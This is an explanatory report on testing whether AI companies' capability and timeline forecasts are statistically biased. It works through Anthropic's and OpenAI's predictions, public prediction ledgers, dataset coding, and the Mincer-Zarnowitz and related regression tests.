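# Testing whether AI labs' capability and timeline forecasts are systematically biased

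## What does it mean to say that a forecast is biased?

AI companies regularly publish predictions about how capable their systems will become, and when. Investors use these predictions when they value companies, recruits when they choose employers, and governments when they set policy. Since the 1960s, economists have tested whether the growth and inflation forecasts of central banks and finance ministries are consistently too high or consistently too low, and whether the forecasters failed to use information they had. The same tests work for AI predictions that are precise enough to check.

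In a March submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines, could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Anthropic, like OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, is an AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. An official who reads the submission has to decide how much to discount its forecast. If milestones have usually come a year later than the labs predicted, the official can add a year. If they have come early about as often as late, adding a year makes the estimate worse, and it is more sensible to plan for a wide range of dates. The labs may also have been too cautious, in which case any discount would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

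A forecaster is biased in the statistical sense if the errors in their past forecasts tend to fall in the same direction. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which a biased forecaster is one with a stake in the answer. A company that profits from excitement about AI may still be unbiased if its errors cancel out, while a disinterested academic who always predicts events two years too early is biased.

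### Error, bias and efficiency

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. If a lab predicts that its next model will score 80% on a test and the model scores 72%, the error is −8 points. For a timeline, the error is the actual date minus the predicted date. If a lab predicts that it will release a model in January and releases it in July, the error is +6 months.

Bias is an average error that differs from zero over many forecasts. A lab whose milestones arrive, on average, six months after the predicted dates has a bias of six months; a single late model is only a miss. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, set out this definition and warned that lack of bias does not imply accuracy. Writing *u* for the error, they split the average squared error into two parts:

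E(*u*²) = [E(*u*)]² + σ²(*u*)

The first term is the square of the bias. The second is the variance of the errors, which measures how widely they scatter around their own average. A forecaster with no bias but widely scattered errors can easily do worse than one with a small bias and hardly any scatter.

Efficiency is a stricter standard than requiring errors to average zero. A forecast is efficient if nothing the forecaster could have known at the time would have predicted the error. Suppose a lab's predictions ran too high whenever it was about to raise money and too low in other months. The errors might average zero, but anyone who knew when the lab was about to raise money could have improved the forecasts. Mincer and Zarnowitz used a narrower version of efficiency, in which the error must be unrelated to the forecast itself. A simple regression can check this.

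Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives AI milestones a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

A forecaster can have some of these properties without the others. In the table below, four invented forecasters predict how an AI model will score on four tests. A, B and C each predict a score, with the error in brackets, and D gives the probability that the score will be above 50. Four tests would be too few to draw conclusions from in practice, so the table stands for a pattern that repeats over hundreds.

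| Test | Actual score | A | B | C | D: chance of a score above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 (+20) | 55 (+5) | 63 (−3) | 50% (happened) |
| 2 | 20 | 40 (−20) | 35 (−15) | 23 (−3) | 50% (did not) |
| 3 | 80 | 60 (+20) | 65 (+15) | 83 (−3) | 50% (happened) |
| 4 | 40 | 60 (−20) | 45 (−5) | 43 (−3) | 50% (did not) |
| Average error | | 0 | 0 | −3 | |
| Average squared error | | 400 | 125 | 9 | |

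A is unbiased but very inaccurate. B is also unbiased, and more accurate than A, but inefficient because its forecasts are all too close to 50: too low when they are above 50 and too high when they are below it. A reader who noticed this could get all four scores exactly right by doubling each forecast's distance from 50. C is the only biased forecaster of the three and by far the most accurate. D is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events happened, but doesn't help anyone predict which tests the model will do well on.

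B's fault occurs in real institutions. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (Seong and Lee, 2025) examines forecasts that the bank published between 1999 and 2024. The 25 forecasts made three quarters ahead had an average error of −0.30 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. But the forecasts were too high on average when inflation was below the bank's official target at the time of the forecast, and too low on average when it was above. Seong and Lee call this a state-dependent bias. It is also a failure of efficiency, because anyone could see at the time which side of the target inflation was on. A test of the overall average does not detect it.

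Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a similar pattern in 69 AI forecasting questions that had resolved, meaning that a stated rule had decided what happened. He found no evidence of bias across all the questions together. But AI systems had done better on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) than the forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of research papers had grown less than expected. A lab's forecasts could also show no bias on average because its errors about coding went in one direction and its errors about robots went in the other.

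### Revisions and the cost of being wrong

Forecasters often predict the same event several times. Economists call these predictions fixed-event forecasts, and the change from one to the next is a revision. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for instance, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028, a revision of about a year and a half. Coding counts as fully automated here when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

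Revisions can be used to test a forecast's efficiency before anyone knows the outcome. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, argued that if a forecast contains all the available information, past revisions cannot predict the next one. A forecaster who moves a date back by three months every quarter, for years, should have moved it further at the start. Nordhaus found that economic and energy forecasts mostly fail this standard, with successive revisions tending to go the same way in 50 of 51 tests.

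A loss function describes how bad a forecaster considers errors of each size and direction. With squared error, a miss of ten points is four times as bad as a miss of five, whatever its direction. In practice, errors in one direction are often worse. An AI lab that buys chips a year too early pays for idle machines, while one that buys them a year too late may lose customers to a rival. If the delay is the more expensive mistake, the best date for planning is earlier than the date the lab actually expects, and its errors will not average zero even if it has misjudged nothing. Central banks may also skew their forecasts deliberately. Seong and Lee cite a 2008 study by Capistrán, which inferred from the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts that it treated overestimating inflation as less serious than underestimating it. A biased record is therefore compatible with sound private judgement, and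 tests for bias cannot by themselves show whether a forecaster misjudged or skewed the forecast on purpose.

### Too fast, too slow

A prediction about AI is too fast if it expected more progress than occurred, or expected it earlier, and too slow if it expected less progress, or expected it later. These terms are useful because the sign of the error can be misleading. The error is negative when a lab overestimates a test score and positive when it expects a model too early, but both predictions are too fast. On some measures, lower is also better, such as perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Prieto had to reverse the scale for these questions before pooling them with the rest.

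Prieto and many others use the word "optimistic", but it mixes the speed of progress with whether progress is welcome. The two usually coincide in economics, since nearly everyone prefers more growth to less, but they may not with AI. In its submission, Anthropic expects powerful AI to bring large gains in prosperity and also warns that it could be used to make biological weapons. Someone who worries mainly about the weapons would consider a forecast of early arrival pessimistic.

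### Numbers, dates and probabilities

Predictions about AI are stated as numbers, dates or probabilities. Anthropic's submission gave a number, projecting that by 2027 training a single leading model would need about five gigawatts of electrical power. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a probability of 30% that machines would match human intelligence by 2040.

Each form needs its own check. If the forecast is a number, its error can be calculated as soon as someone measures the outcome. If it is a date, the error can't be calculated until the event happens, and statisticians call the missing observation censored. A single probability can't be checked against one outcome. The 30% could have been reasonable whether or not machines match human intelligence by 2040, so one has to look at many probabilities together. Translating one form into another takes guesswork. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying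 how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* converts Kokotajlo's 30% into an even chance by "something like" 2070, and adds a question mark.

A forecast date can also be ambiguous. When forecasters are unsure when something will happen, the single date they give may be the mean, the median (the year by which the event has an even chance of having happened) or the mode (the most likely year). Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029, 15% to 2032, 15% to 2037 and 10% to 2047. The mode is 2027, the median is 2029, and the mean falls between 2031 and 2032 because the small chance of a very long wait makes it later. If there is any chance that the event never happens, there is no mean date.

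The choice of which number to report can create the appearance of bias. Suppose this forecaster makes many such predictions and the probabilities are exactly right. The average error is zero if the forecaster reports the mean, +2.75 years for the median, and +4.75 years for the most likely year, which makes the forecaster look seriously biased toward early dates. A fairer check for medians is to count how often the event comes before or after the stated date.

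Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that a score can be badly misleading when it doesn't suit the quantity being forecast. In a simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" who knew the process that generated the prices always forecast the true mean, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. Gneiting scored both by average absolute error, and the pessimist did slightly better, with an error of 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. This score favors forecasts of the median, which in this case was less than half the mean. When the statistician knew in advance how the forecasts would be scored and reported medians, the statistician's error fell to 0.86. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) makes the same point about predictions of when something will happen: average absolute error is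 a fair score for medians but not for means.

Forecasters rarely say which summary of their probabilities a single prediction represents, and they are rarely asked. In *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) checked this using a survey of US economists that collects both a single prediction and a set of probabilities from each person. Most single predictions were close to the centre of the person's own probabilities. The rest tended to be more favourable about the economy than those probabilities. In an earlier version, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006) also found that forecasters who gave these more favourable predictions in one survey tended to do so again in later ones, and advised against asking for single predictions at all.

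Newspaper coverage of AI forecasts has already confused the most likely year with the median. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, was named after the year they thought most likely. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most human work, was then 2028, and by January 2026 it had moved to December 2030. According to the AI Futures Project, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other papers compared the old most likely year with new medians, which made the forecasts seem to have changed more than they had.

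Anthropic's prediction raises the same problem. The submission's "as soon as" reads like an early possibility rather than a best guess. Elsewhere in the submission, Anthropic says that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. Anthropic's public announcement was firmer: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". If powerful AI arrived in early 2028, the announcement would be wrong, but both statements in the submission would still hold.

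### Whose forecasts?

To tell whether labs have a bias of their own, we need to compare them with other forecasters who faced the same uncertainty. If everyone underestimated progress in 2025, the year was surprising, but if only the labs overestimated it, the cause is probably something about the labs.

One comparison group is independent forecasters, meaning people and organisations that do not sell AI models. It includes the AI Futures Project, academics who answer surveys, and superforecasters, whom researchers select for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews one such set of predictions, from a survey by AI Digest. "Independent" is a relative term, because Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, used to work at OpenAI.

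The other comparison group is prediction platforms, websites that collect forecasts from many people on questions with fixed resolution rules. Metaculus, the main example, publishes a median of its users' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. It has also published a second figure that gives more weight to users with better records and moves the combined probability further from 50%, to correct for crowds' tendency to be too cautious.

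Forecasts of advanced AI differ widely between groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that some lab leaders expected AGI within one to four years, while prediction markets pointed to the 2030s. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. Some of the spread comes from different definitions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* is typical of how the press treats the gap. Disagreement alone cannot show which side is biased, because that requires comparing the forecasts with outcomes.

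As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply the full set of econometric tests to the AI labs' own forecasts. Prieto's comes closest, but it tests only for bias and uses a platform's forecasts. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* examines revisions to forecasts on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on all subjects. It finds that a rise one day usually preceded a small fall the next, though forecasts on the most popular questions had a slight tendency to keep moving in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing econometricians into the field, but they also note that nobody has a track record on AGI and that good calibration on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to it. For now, the tests have to use narrower predictions about scores, releases and spending whose outcomes are already known.

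## Which predictions by AI companies can be tested?

Only some of what AI companies publish about the future is a testable forecast, as three passages in Anthropic's submission to the White House show. The five-gigawatt projection has a quantity and a year, so anyone with the power figures can check it. Anthropic also anticipated "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years, but it did not define "dramatic", so no outcome could prove it wrong. Finally, it urged the government to aim for 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. This is a recommendation, so a shortfall would not be a forecasting error.

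### Where companies make predictions

Predictions in official documents are the easiest to use, because they have a date and fixed wording, and the company cannot later dismiss them as one employee's opinion. They are also rare. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, knew of no AI company except Anthropic with an official timeline for AGI.

Executives' interviews and essays contain many more predictions, in less precise language. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may be" writing essentially all of it. He did not say whose code he meant. Greenblatt thought that by October AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's own staff committed. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an online list of failed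 forecasts, used public estimates of 25–30% at major companies. Both judged that the prediction had failed, but the size of the error depends heavily on which figure one uses.

Securities filings are likely to be more cautious. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its business and risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. US law partly protects forecasts that come with specific warnings, but not in an initial public offering, so lawyers have good reason to hedge predictions or remove them. Filings are probably a better source for predictions about spending and computing capacity than for predictions about when AI will match human researchers.

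Outsiders rarely see the forecasts that a lab uses to buy chips and hire staff, which would reveal the most about its judgement. The Federal Reserve releases its staff's internal forecasts after about five years, so economists can test them. AI labs have no similar practice. In the October 2025 livestream *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called sharing the company's internal goals a "somewhat unusual step". Companies also choose which internal dates to share, so the public ones are unlikely to be a fair sample.

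### A coding sheet, and Anthropic's "powerful AI"

To test statements from such different places, a researcher first has to record the same fields for each one. Social scientists call the list of fields a coding sheet. The coding sheet below has eight fields, and the last column shows what Anthropic itself supplied for its best-known prediction.

| Field | What the coder records | Anthropic's "powerful AI" prediction |
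|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Name, role, and the company the person speaks for | Anthropic, citing Amodei |
| Date | When the words first appeared | March 2025 |
| Exact words | The whole sentence with its hedges, and a saved copy of the page | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" |
| Threshold | What has to happen | Intellect at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and three other abilities |
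| Deadline | The last day on which the event would count | None more exact than "early 2027" |
| Implied probability | A number, or a range if the words are vague | None |
| Resolution rule | The observation that would settle the matter | None |
| Who resolves | The person or body that applies the rule | Nobody |

Even when a prediction's source and wording look clear, they need checking. Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic who expected powerful AI so soon, Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark, so "Anthropic expects" may describe the views of its leaders better than those of its staff. Anthropic's announcement also worded the prediction more firmly than the source it cited, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei wrote only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that it might take much longer.

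Greenblatt tried to fill in the rest, so that events could prove the prediction wrong. Anthropic had listed abilities without naming a test for them. Greenblatt went back to Amodei's essay, which describes millions of copies of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and worked out what such a system would have to be able to do:

- carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people do it now;
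- do virtually all the remote scientific work of any given company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies for perhaps a quarter or more of such work in the United States.

If AI systems obviously cannot do any of these things at the start of July 2027, Greenblatt will consider the prediction clearly falsified. This rule covers only failure. If AI can do its own research by then but cannot do most office jobs, a coder would need a further rule for partial success. None of the three thresholds directly tests the last ability on Anthropic's list, controlling laboratory equipment, robots and factory tools. Greenblatt thinks the first threshold is the easiest to judge, but mainly for people who work at AI companies. Anthropic predicted only that powerful AI would exist by early 2027, not that it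 would release such a system, and a lab could keep one to itself for a while.

The deadline also required interpretation. Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, then generously allowed six. But Anthropic wrote "late 2026 or 2027" in the submission itself, so anyone scoring the prediction by that wording has to wait until the end of December 2027.

The probability is the hardest part of a prediction to determine. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but it may refer to the most likely date, whose probability can be far below 50%. Other statements by Anthropic and Amodei, with words like "could", sounded to Greenblatt more like a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. Greenblatt took "will be built during this Administration" to mean maybe 80% by January 2029, but thought it was compatible with only 25% by early 2027. Greenblatt, whose own estimate was 6%,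 eventually assumed that the prediction meant about 50%.

How much we can learn from the outcome depends on the probability assigned to "we expect". Suppose the deadline passes without powerful AI. Greenblatt gave that a probability of 94%, and on the 50% reading Anthropic gave it 50%. The evidence then favours Greenblatt's view by 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9 to 1, which is weak. If "we expect" meant 80%, the ratio is 0.94/0.20, or 4.7 to 1. If it meant 25%, the ratio is only about 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Powerful AI arriving by the deadline would be much stronger evidence, favouring Anthropic by 0.50/0.06, or more than 8 to 1, on the 50% reading. A coder should therefore enter a range, here perhaps 25% to 80%, and repeat every later test at both ends.

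Anthropic had published almost no intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt constructed some from the *AI 2027* scenario to test the company's forecast before 2027. Greenblatt estimated that real progress in late 2025 had reached the point the scenario had set for June 2025. The scenario allowed 27 months from that point to something like powerful AI, but Anthropic's date left only 17, so Greenblatt shortened the remaining steps to about 60% of their length. In the resulting timeline, AI makes a lab's research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and five times as productive by September, and automates their work completely in December. Greenblatt personally expected AI to make them only about 1.75 times as productive by the end of 2026.

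These milestones are useful for judging whose view of AI progress is proving more accurate. But Anthropic never stated them, and a missed milestone might only mean that Greenblatt guessed the path wrongly. A dataset should therefore mark them as derived and exclude them from any test of Anthropic's own forecasts.

### Goals, and companies that grade themselves

In an October 2025 livestream, Pachocki said OpenAI was planning for AI "research interns" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He presented the dates as internal goals and added that OpenAI "may be quite wrong about them".

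A goal is a result that someone is trying to achieve, while a forecast is a result that someone expects. A manager may sensibly set dates that the team has a 30% chance of meeting, because tight deadlines make people work faster. The team will miss about seven in ten of those dates, and a researcher who mistook them for forecasts would wrongly conclude that the manager was badly biased toward early dates. A company also has some power over whether it meets a goal, since it can move people and chips to the project or settle for a weaker version of the product.

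In practice, speakers switch between forecasts and goals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the same audience that the dates were "plausible" and that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". Later, while discussing data centres, he spoke of this research coming to fruition, "which we think it will". The first remark suggests a modest probability, and the second suggests one above 50%. Journalists then removed most of the doubt. The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction", and the headline of Bellan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025) has no hedge. Greenblatt could not tell to what extent OpenAI meant the 2028 date as a prediction. The safest approach is to code from the original words, record whether each statement is a forecast, a goal or a recommendation, and analyse goals separately unless the speaker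 also says how likely they are.

OpenAI's first deadline has passed, and the company has assessed its own result. At the livestream, Pachocki had described interns that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of computing power, but he didn't say how anyone would measure this. By March 2026, he was describing a system that could take over tasks of a few days, according to The Decoder. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the same company had chosen the target, defined it, measured it and announced the result.

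OpenAI could still be right. It had used the "few days" standard in public six months earlier, and it called its measurements preliminary. But much of its evidence was about how heavily researchers use AI. By mid-August, its agents (AI systems that work through tasks on their own) were doing 3.1 working days of work for every working day of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. OpenAI also reported that agents were succeeding more often at the tasks researchers gave them, although people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. It gave no pass mark for tasks of several days.

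In November, OpenAI also estimated that agents working without help in October had completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). A lenient grader could say the prediction was met, because the definition allows for human direction and interns often need help. A strict one could say it was missed, because a system that usually fails alone at a day's work cannot do several days' work. Both verdicts fit the definition, and OpenAI had an interest in which one it chose.

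Self-grading also affects which results become public. Companies have every reason to announce the goals they meet and can stop mentioning the ones they miss. Altman did not list the goals that OpenAI had missed miserably. A dataset based on companies' own announcements would consist mostly of successes.

There is still time to agree on a rule for judging whether OpenAI meets its March 2028 target of an automated researcher, but descriptions of that system so far differ. Pachocki spoke of a system "autonomously delivering on larger research projects". Fortune (2026) described one that could set its own research questions, and OpenAI wrote in September 2026 of one that can work under human supervision. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying the goal was to have an automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". An AI that completes large projects chosen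 by people would meet Pachocki's description but not Fortune's. A workable rule would specify the size of the projects, who selects them, what share the AI has to complete, how much help it may receive, and who outside the company will judge the result.

### Public ledgers as data

Several websites already collect AI predictions and their outcomes. Using them would save a researcher months of work, but the entries on most of them were selected in ways that make a test of bias meaningless.

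The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is the clearest case. The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* credits it to Patrick Grady, whose stated purpose is "neither ridicule nor vindication". Under the rules in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions' *Methodology & scope*, a prediction whose date has passed can enter only if events have falsified it or the forecaster has withdrawn it. Predictions that came true have no place in it. Statisticians call this selecting on the outcome, and it can create bias out of nothing. Take a lab whose predicted dates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 12 months. Half of its events come late, and those that do are late by an average of

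12 × √(2/π) ≈ 9.6 months.

Anyone who saw only the late ones would conclude that the lab is almost ten months too fast.

The Archive also assigns specific deadlines to vague remarks. In 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". The Archive gives this a deadline of 2021. It also lists a statement by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as a failed prediction, though the statement begins "One of our goals".

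AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026, one as a success and four as failures. But it sets out to log the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be the most extreme. If ten unbiased forecasters each name a date, with independent errors of the same size as before, the earliest date will be about 18 months too early on average. The sample also mixes groups that a test of the labs has to separate. Three of the four failures came from leaders of AI labs (Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI), while the success came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who works for none of them.

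In other ways AI Forecast Ledger is a good example to follow. It states how it grades each claim, saves copies of much of its evidence and keeps a history of its verdicts. Two AI models also check verdicts blind, although one of them is xAI's Grok. But its entry on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, shows what can go wrong when someone writes the grading rule after the outcome is known. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger grades this by whether the number of radiologists fell. That is a reasonable test of the advice, but Hinton's forecast was about how well AI would perform, and hospitals might keep their radiologists even if AI read scans better.

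The data also depend on how often the same person is counted. Keenable has published several versions of its list of failed predictions. One counts every statement and contains 44 predictions by 30 people, including six by Musk. Another has the same cutoff date, 28 August 2026, but allows only one prediction per person and contains 23. Keenable has also published a list of 29 that allows one per person. Musk's six statements are not six independent pieces of evidence about AI forecasting, and four of them concern self-driving cars, which he promised as head of Tesla, not of an AI lab. But keeping only one statement per person discards the revisions needed for Nordhaus's test. It is better to keep every statement and record which ones share a speaker and an event, so that analysts can group them.

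The two lists are also not independent, since Keenable cites the Archive as its source for Hinton's failed prediction. Pooling them would count some predictions twice, and any mistake in the Archive could carry over into Keenable's list.

State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids these selection problems. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the report grades all of them a year later without changing the wording. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 23 were misses and 13 were partly right. Because the report grades its own predictions, it advises readers to treat the partial verdicts "with appropriate suspicion". The success rate is 48% if every partial verdict counts as a miss and 67% if every one counts as a hit. For the ten predictions from 2025, five of which were graded partly right, the range is 20% to 70%.

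Even this record of hits and misses does not measure bias. The hit rate depends on how difficult the predictions were, and "missed" can mean that an event came a month late or that it never came. Measuring forecast error in months also requires the date when the event eventually happened.

### How to build a sound dataset

Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing their sources before looking at any predictions. They might list every official post and government submission by five labs between 2023 and 2026, along with every public interview their chief executives gave. Coders then read all of it and record every prediction that gives a date. This captures cautious forecasts and early successes that people have forgotten, and it establishes the total number of forecasts. The coders also need to keep predictions whose deadlines haven't passed, because dropping them would exclude the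 slowest events.

The coders should fill in all eight fields before anyone looks up what happened. Otherwise knowing the outcome will affect how they read words like "could" and "early". This knowledge is hard to avoid for famous predictions, because anyone qualified to classify Amodei's remark about code probably knows how it turned out. Hiding the speaker's name helps a little. It also helps to have one group write and publish the resolution rules before a second group applies them.

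At least two people should code each statement independently and report how often they agree. The raw percentage can flatter them, because most sentences in a company's blog are not forecasts and two careless coders will agree on those. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of statements on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders read 100 statements and each marks 20 as forecasts. By chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Of the 28 statements that at least one coder marked, both marked only 12. With so much disagreement, the researcher should tighten the definitions and code the statements again, or run every test on both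 coders' versions of the data.

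## How does the standard regression test for bias work?

A researcher can plot a set of forecasts on the horizontal axis against their outcomes on the vertical axis. If every forecast were exactly right, all the points would lie on the 45-degree line through the origin, which Mincer and Zarnowitz called the line of perfect forecasts. In practice, the points scatter, and the standard test checks whether they scatter around that line or a different one.

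### The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression

The researcher fits a straight line to the points:

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast + *e*

Here *a* is the intercept, *b* is the slope, and *e* is the part of each outcome that the line does not explain. Forecasters pass if their record is compatible with both *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, because those values give the line of perfect forecasts. Statisticians call this pair of conditions a joint null hypothesis.

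The reason for *b* = 1 follows from the definition of a forecast error. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. Since each outcome equals the forecast plus the error *u*,

*b* = Cov(forecast + *u*, forecast) / Var(forecast) = 1 + Cov(*u*, forecast) / Var(forecast)

The slope is therefore 1 only if the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts, which is Mincer and Zarnowitz's narrow version of efficiency. If the errors also average zero, *a* has to be 0.

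The three invented forecasters who predicted test scores at the start of this report show what different results mean. C was always 3 points too high, which gives *a* = −3 and *b* = 1, and subtracting 3 from every forecast corrects it. B's forecasts were all too close to 50, which gives *a* = −50 and *b* = 2. A slope above 1 means that the forecasts are too close to the middle, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. A passes with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, despite missing by 20 points every time, because the regression detects only errors that a straight-line correction could remove.

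The intercept is easy to misread as the bias. The two are equal only when the slope is 1. In general,

average error = *a* + (*b* − 1) × average forecast

For B, whose forecasts averaged 50, this is −50 + 1 × 50 = 0.

The regression splits the average squared error into three parts: the squared bias, (1 − *b*)² times the variance of the forecasts, which comes from the slope differing from 1, and the variance of *e*. Mincer and Zarnowitz calculated each part's share for American business forecasts covering 1953–63. One group's forecasts of consumer spending averaged $287.6 billion when the actual average was $296.4 billion, and this bias accounted for 76% of the squared error. In another group's forecasts of gross national product (GNP), a slope of 0.925 accounted for 55% of the squared error and bias for only 5%. Even a slope close to 1 can add a lot to the squared error when the forecasts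 cover a wide range.

### Testing the average error alone

B fails the joint test but is not biased. *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts* (Holden and Peel, 1990) showed that *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 is sufficient for unbiasedness but not necessary. The average error is zero whenever *a* equals (1 − *b*) times the average forecast, and many pairs of values satisfy that.

The simpler test that now bears their names regresses the error on a constant:

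error = *d* + *e*

The null hypothesis is *d* = 0. The best estimate of *d* is the average error, so the test is an ordinary t-test. The researcher divides the average error by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of the number of errors.

Seong and Lee ran both tests on the Bank of Korea's forecasts. For inflation four quarters ahead, they had 26 forecasts and estimated *a* = 1.56 and *b* = 0.42, which firmly rejects the joint hypothesis. But the average error was 0.13 percentage points, and chance would produce one at least that large about three times in four. The average error was small because the fitted line crosses the line of perfect forecasts close to the bank's average forecast of 2.46%. When the bank forecast 3.5%, the fitted line gives inflation of about 3.0%, and when it forecast 1.5%, the line gives about 2.2%. The forecasts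 were too extreme, but not too high or too low overall. A lab's forecasts could fail the joint test for this reason too, so the average error is the better first check of whether AI labs generally predict progress too early.

Both tests treat each forecast as a mean. In *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) test median forecasts using only the signs of the errors. The result can depend on whether forecasts are treated as means, medians or most likely values. Using nearly 4,000 answers to a New York Federal Reserve survey about people's future earnings, they could reject the hypothesis that respondents were giving rational means or medians, but not the hypothesis that they were giving the most likely value.

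### Testing for ignored information

To test efficiency in the full sense, the researcher regresses the error on something the forecaster could have known at the time:

error = *c* + *d* × information + *e*

If the forecaster used the information well, *c* and *d* are both zero. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) instead adds the information to a version of the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression suited to medians. One of its simulations uses forecasts that meet the basic conditions but violate the extended ones, so a forecaster can pass the basic test while ignoring useful information.

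For AI forecasts, an obvious piece of information to test is the existing trend, such as how many points a benchmark gained in the previous year. If *d* is 0.3, the forecasts were 3 points lower relative to the outcome for every extra 10 points the benchmark had gained, so the forecasters gave the trend too little weight.

Another candidate is the forecaster's own last error. If a lab's releases come later than predicted two years in a row, *d* will tend to be positive, and the lab is not learning from its record. But the forecaster must have been able to know the error before making the new forecast. A lab that makes a two-year forecast every January does not learn the error in its 2025 forecast until January 2027, so it cannot use that error in its 2026 forecast.

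Zarnowitz (1992), in *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts*, favoured tests based on past forecasts and errors because outsiders rarely know what other information a forecaster had. But forecasters know more than their past errors, so passing such a test is still weak evidence of efficiency.

Trends can also make forecasts look better than they are. Mincer and Zarnowitz found slopes of 0.93 to 0.96 when they compared three groups' forecasts of the level of GNP with the outcomes, but only 0.68 to 0.77 for the yearly changes. Part of the drop comes from errors in the starting figures, and the rest from the forecasters not making full use of the last known value. Record scores on AI benchmarks cannot fall, so a researcher should test forecasts of the gain as well as the score.

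Strong trends can cause false alarms too. In *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1987), Webb simulated 1,000 series in which each value was the previous one plus a random step. The best possible forecast of each value is the previous value, and a valid test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that these forecasts are unbiased in about 50 of the series. The joint test rejected it in 189. A test of the average error would not have this problem, because the errors are the random steps.

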